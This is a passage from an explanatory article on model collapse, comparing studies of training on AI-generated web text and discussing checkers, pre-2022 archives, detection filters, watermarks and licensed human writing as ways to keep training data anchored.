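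When less than half of the new data is model-generated, the squared error of the mean falls about as fast as it would with real data alone, so doubling the data roughly halves that error. The error falls much more slowly when more than half is model-generated.

| Generated share of new data | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
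| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times |

In a simulation, a pool of a million values contained roughly 100,000 real values, and the other 90% or so were generated. An estimate from the whole pool was only about as accurate as one from 100 real values. Removing the generated values would have made the estimate much more accurate.

Estimates of the share of new web pages with AI text range from a third to a half, close to the point where the slowdown begins. The comparison is loose because those estimates include pages that a model only edited, and developers don't train on every page they collect.

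Turgeman and Tirer's result seems to contradict the limit that Dohmatob and colleagues found because the two studies assume different sources of synthetic data. Turgeman and Tirer's synthetic data come from the model being trained, so the data improve as the model learns from real data, while Dohmatob and colleagues assumed a source that never improves. The web probably contains both errors that better models will stop making and misconceptions that every model shares, which may persist.

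| Study | Old data | New real data | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Discarded, or 10% of the originals kept | None | Large loss, or a minor one with 10% kept |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Kept | None | Error stays limited in theory |
| Kazdan and colleagues | Kept, but each model sees a fixed-size sample | None | Error usually levels off, at a higher level |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | One mixed dataset, synthetic part always wrong in the same way | Fixed share | More data eventually stop helping |
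| Turgeman and Tirer | Kept | Fixed share of each batch | Error disappears, very slowly if most new data are generated |

The web also contains text from many models, while most of the experiments trained each model on the output of its predecessors. Dolezal and colleagues call it an open question whether collapse persists when models train on such a mixture. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) likewise found little research on the long-term effects.

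Variety among models should help to the extent that their mistakes differ. In the regression example, suppose ten equally flawed models supply equal parts of the synthetic data. The lasting error falls by 90% if their errors are independent, but by only 54% if the errors have a correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli measured between nine language models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports the general claim that variety helps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on a few synthetic sources instead of many makes a model more fragile.

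*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats models that learn from one another as a network. Whether a model collapses depends on whether unstable sources contaminate its data, and even a model trained only on synthetic data can remain stable.

### How checking can make synthetic data useful

A model can't learn anything new about the world just by sampling its own output. A separate check can add information by showing which samples are right.

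Suppose a model attempts hard maths problems and 5% of its proofs are correct. A proof checker, a program that tests every step against the rules of logic, accepts only the correct ones, so the next model can train on those alone. Acceptance raises the probability that a proof is correct from 5% to 100%, which provides log₂(1 / 0.05) = 4.3 bits of information by the measure that Fallis applied to videos.

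Other checkers are less reliable. Developers often check programs with a test suite, a set of inputs with known correct outputs, but a faulty program can pass if the tests miss its fault. A second language model may accept mistakes that it would have made itself, as Kim and colleagues found. The table uses invented rates to show how much the choice of checker matters.

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct share of accepted answers |
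|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Similar model | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| Test suite with gaps | 100% | 5% | 51% |
| Proof checker | 100% | 0% | 100% |

People do some checking when they choose which chatbot drafts to publish, so AI text on the web isn't a random sample of what models write. But a website owner may choose the draft that attracts the most visitors, which adds information about what people click on rather than what is true.

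Even a perfect checker doesn't preserve variety. If a model finds one kind of proof much more easily than another, most of the accepted proofs will be of the easy kind, and the next model may rarely attempt the other. Developers can counter this by limiting how many similar examples they keep. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examines how each of a model's skills changes as it trains on its own output, which can reveal losses that don't show up in an average score.

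No such checker exists for most facts about current events. If a model writes that a council voted yesterday to close a bridge, no calculation can confirm it. Someone has to have attended the meeting, read the minutes or looked at the bridge. A search may find only another model's version of the story, and such circular sourcing already affects AI assistants. History and local knowledge have the same problem where few records survive.

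### What can anchor training data

Training data also need a trust anchor, meaning material that developers accept as a record of the world or of human writing without relying on another model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the standard protection against model collapse is to keep real human data in the training data.

Web archives from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are the most obvious source of human writing, because they contain hardly any AI text. Shumailov and colleagues warned that companies that trained early could have a lasting advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the leading developers already hold such data. Newcomers can use Common Crawl's older scans, which are public, but they can't easily get material that was never on the open web, such as private forums or records of how people use a popular chatbot. Shumailov and colleagues expect data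 about people's real interactions with models to become more valuable, and the companies that run chatbots hold most of it.

An old archive can't teach a model about anything that happened later, and it contains plenty of human errors and spam. Developers therefore still need new text, and they can try to filter out what machines wrote. If half of a new collection of English pages were AI text, a filter with the error rates that Visokay and colleagues found for Open Pangram would reduce the share to about 23%. If the share were 80%, the filter would reduce it to 54%, which is enough to cause the slowdown that Turgeman and Tirer describe. In other languages, the detector catches only half as many generated texts, so filtering would reduce a 50% share only to about 40%.

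Watermarks could make filtering more accurate. A company can look for its own mark in the pages it collects, but finding other companies' text would take cooperation. Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers share information about provenance, and the detectors that Europe's code of practice requires could serve this purpose. The detectors would still miss unmarked text from open-weight models, and a developer might not want to discard every marked page, since some contain human ideas that a model has translated.

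Developers can also pay for writing by people they have reason to trust. Licensing a newspaper's work gives them new reporting and gives the newspaper income, which would offset some of what it loses to AI assistants. But some newspapers publish AI text without disclosing it, so developers might need to require disclosure in the contract and occasionally check drafts and notes.

Measurements depend least on anyone's writing. A thermometer reading or a laboratory result can contradict what every model predicts. Instruments can fail and people can falsify readings, so developers would still need to know who took a measurement and how. For a council vote, an official record or a reporter who attended serves the same purpose.

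### What continued progress does and does not refute

The growing share of AI text has not ruined newer models, although early warnings suggested it would. Turgeman and Tirer observed in November 2026 that generative models were still improving dramatically, even though developers commonly train on web data that may include earlier models' output. Schaeffer and colleagues quote one such warning from *Scientific American*, which claimed that AI text, even in small quantities, "eventually becomes poisonous" to a model that trains on it.

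This progress is strong evidence against forecasts that ordinary web training would make models useless within a few generations. It doesn't contradict the mathematical results about training that discards old data, because developers don't train that way. It also doesn't show that AI text is harmless, since better methods, more computing power and checked synthetic data also improve models.

In the regression example, training on 1,000 real examples gives an error of about 0.1. With 10,000 examples, 10% of them synthetic, the error falls to 0.02. If all 10,000 were real, it would be 0.01. People who saw only the fivefold improvement would not know that the synthetic data had doubled the error.

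Average scores can rise while rare knowledge disappears. A model may get better at maths and programming, where developers can check its answers, and worse at a regional dialect or the history of a small town. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text to affect mainly pre-training, when a model learns from large collections of text. They expect less effect on later stages, which mostly use newly made data or feedback from tasks.

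A direct test would train two otherwise identical models on equal amounts of text. One would train on text with the AI writing left in, and the other on the same text with the AI writing replaced by human writing from the same period and on the same subjects. Researchers could then compare the models on rare facts and uncommon ways of writing, as well as on standard tests. Comparing a model trained on pre-2022 text with one trained on recent text would be easier, but the newer model would also know about more recent events, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of AI text.
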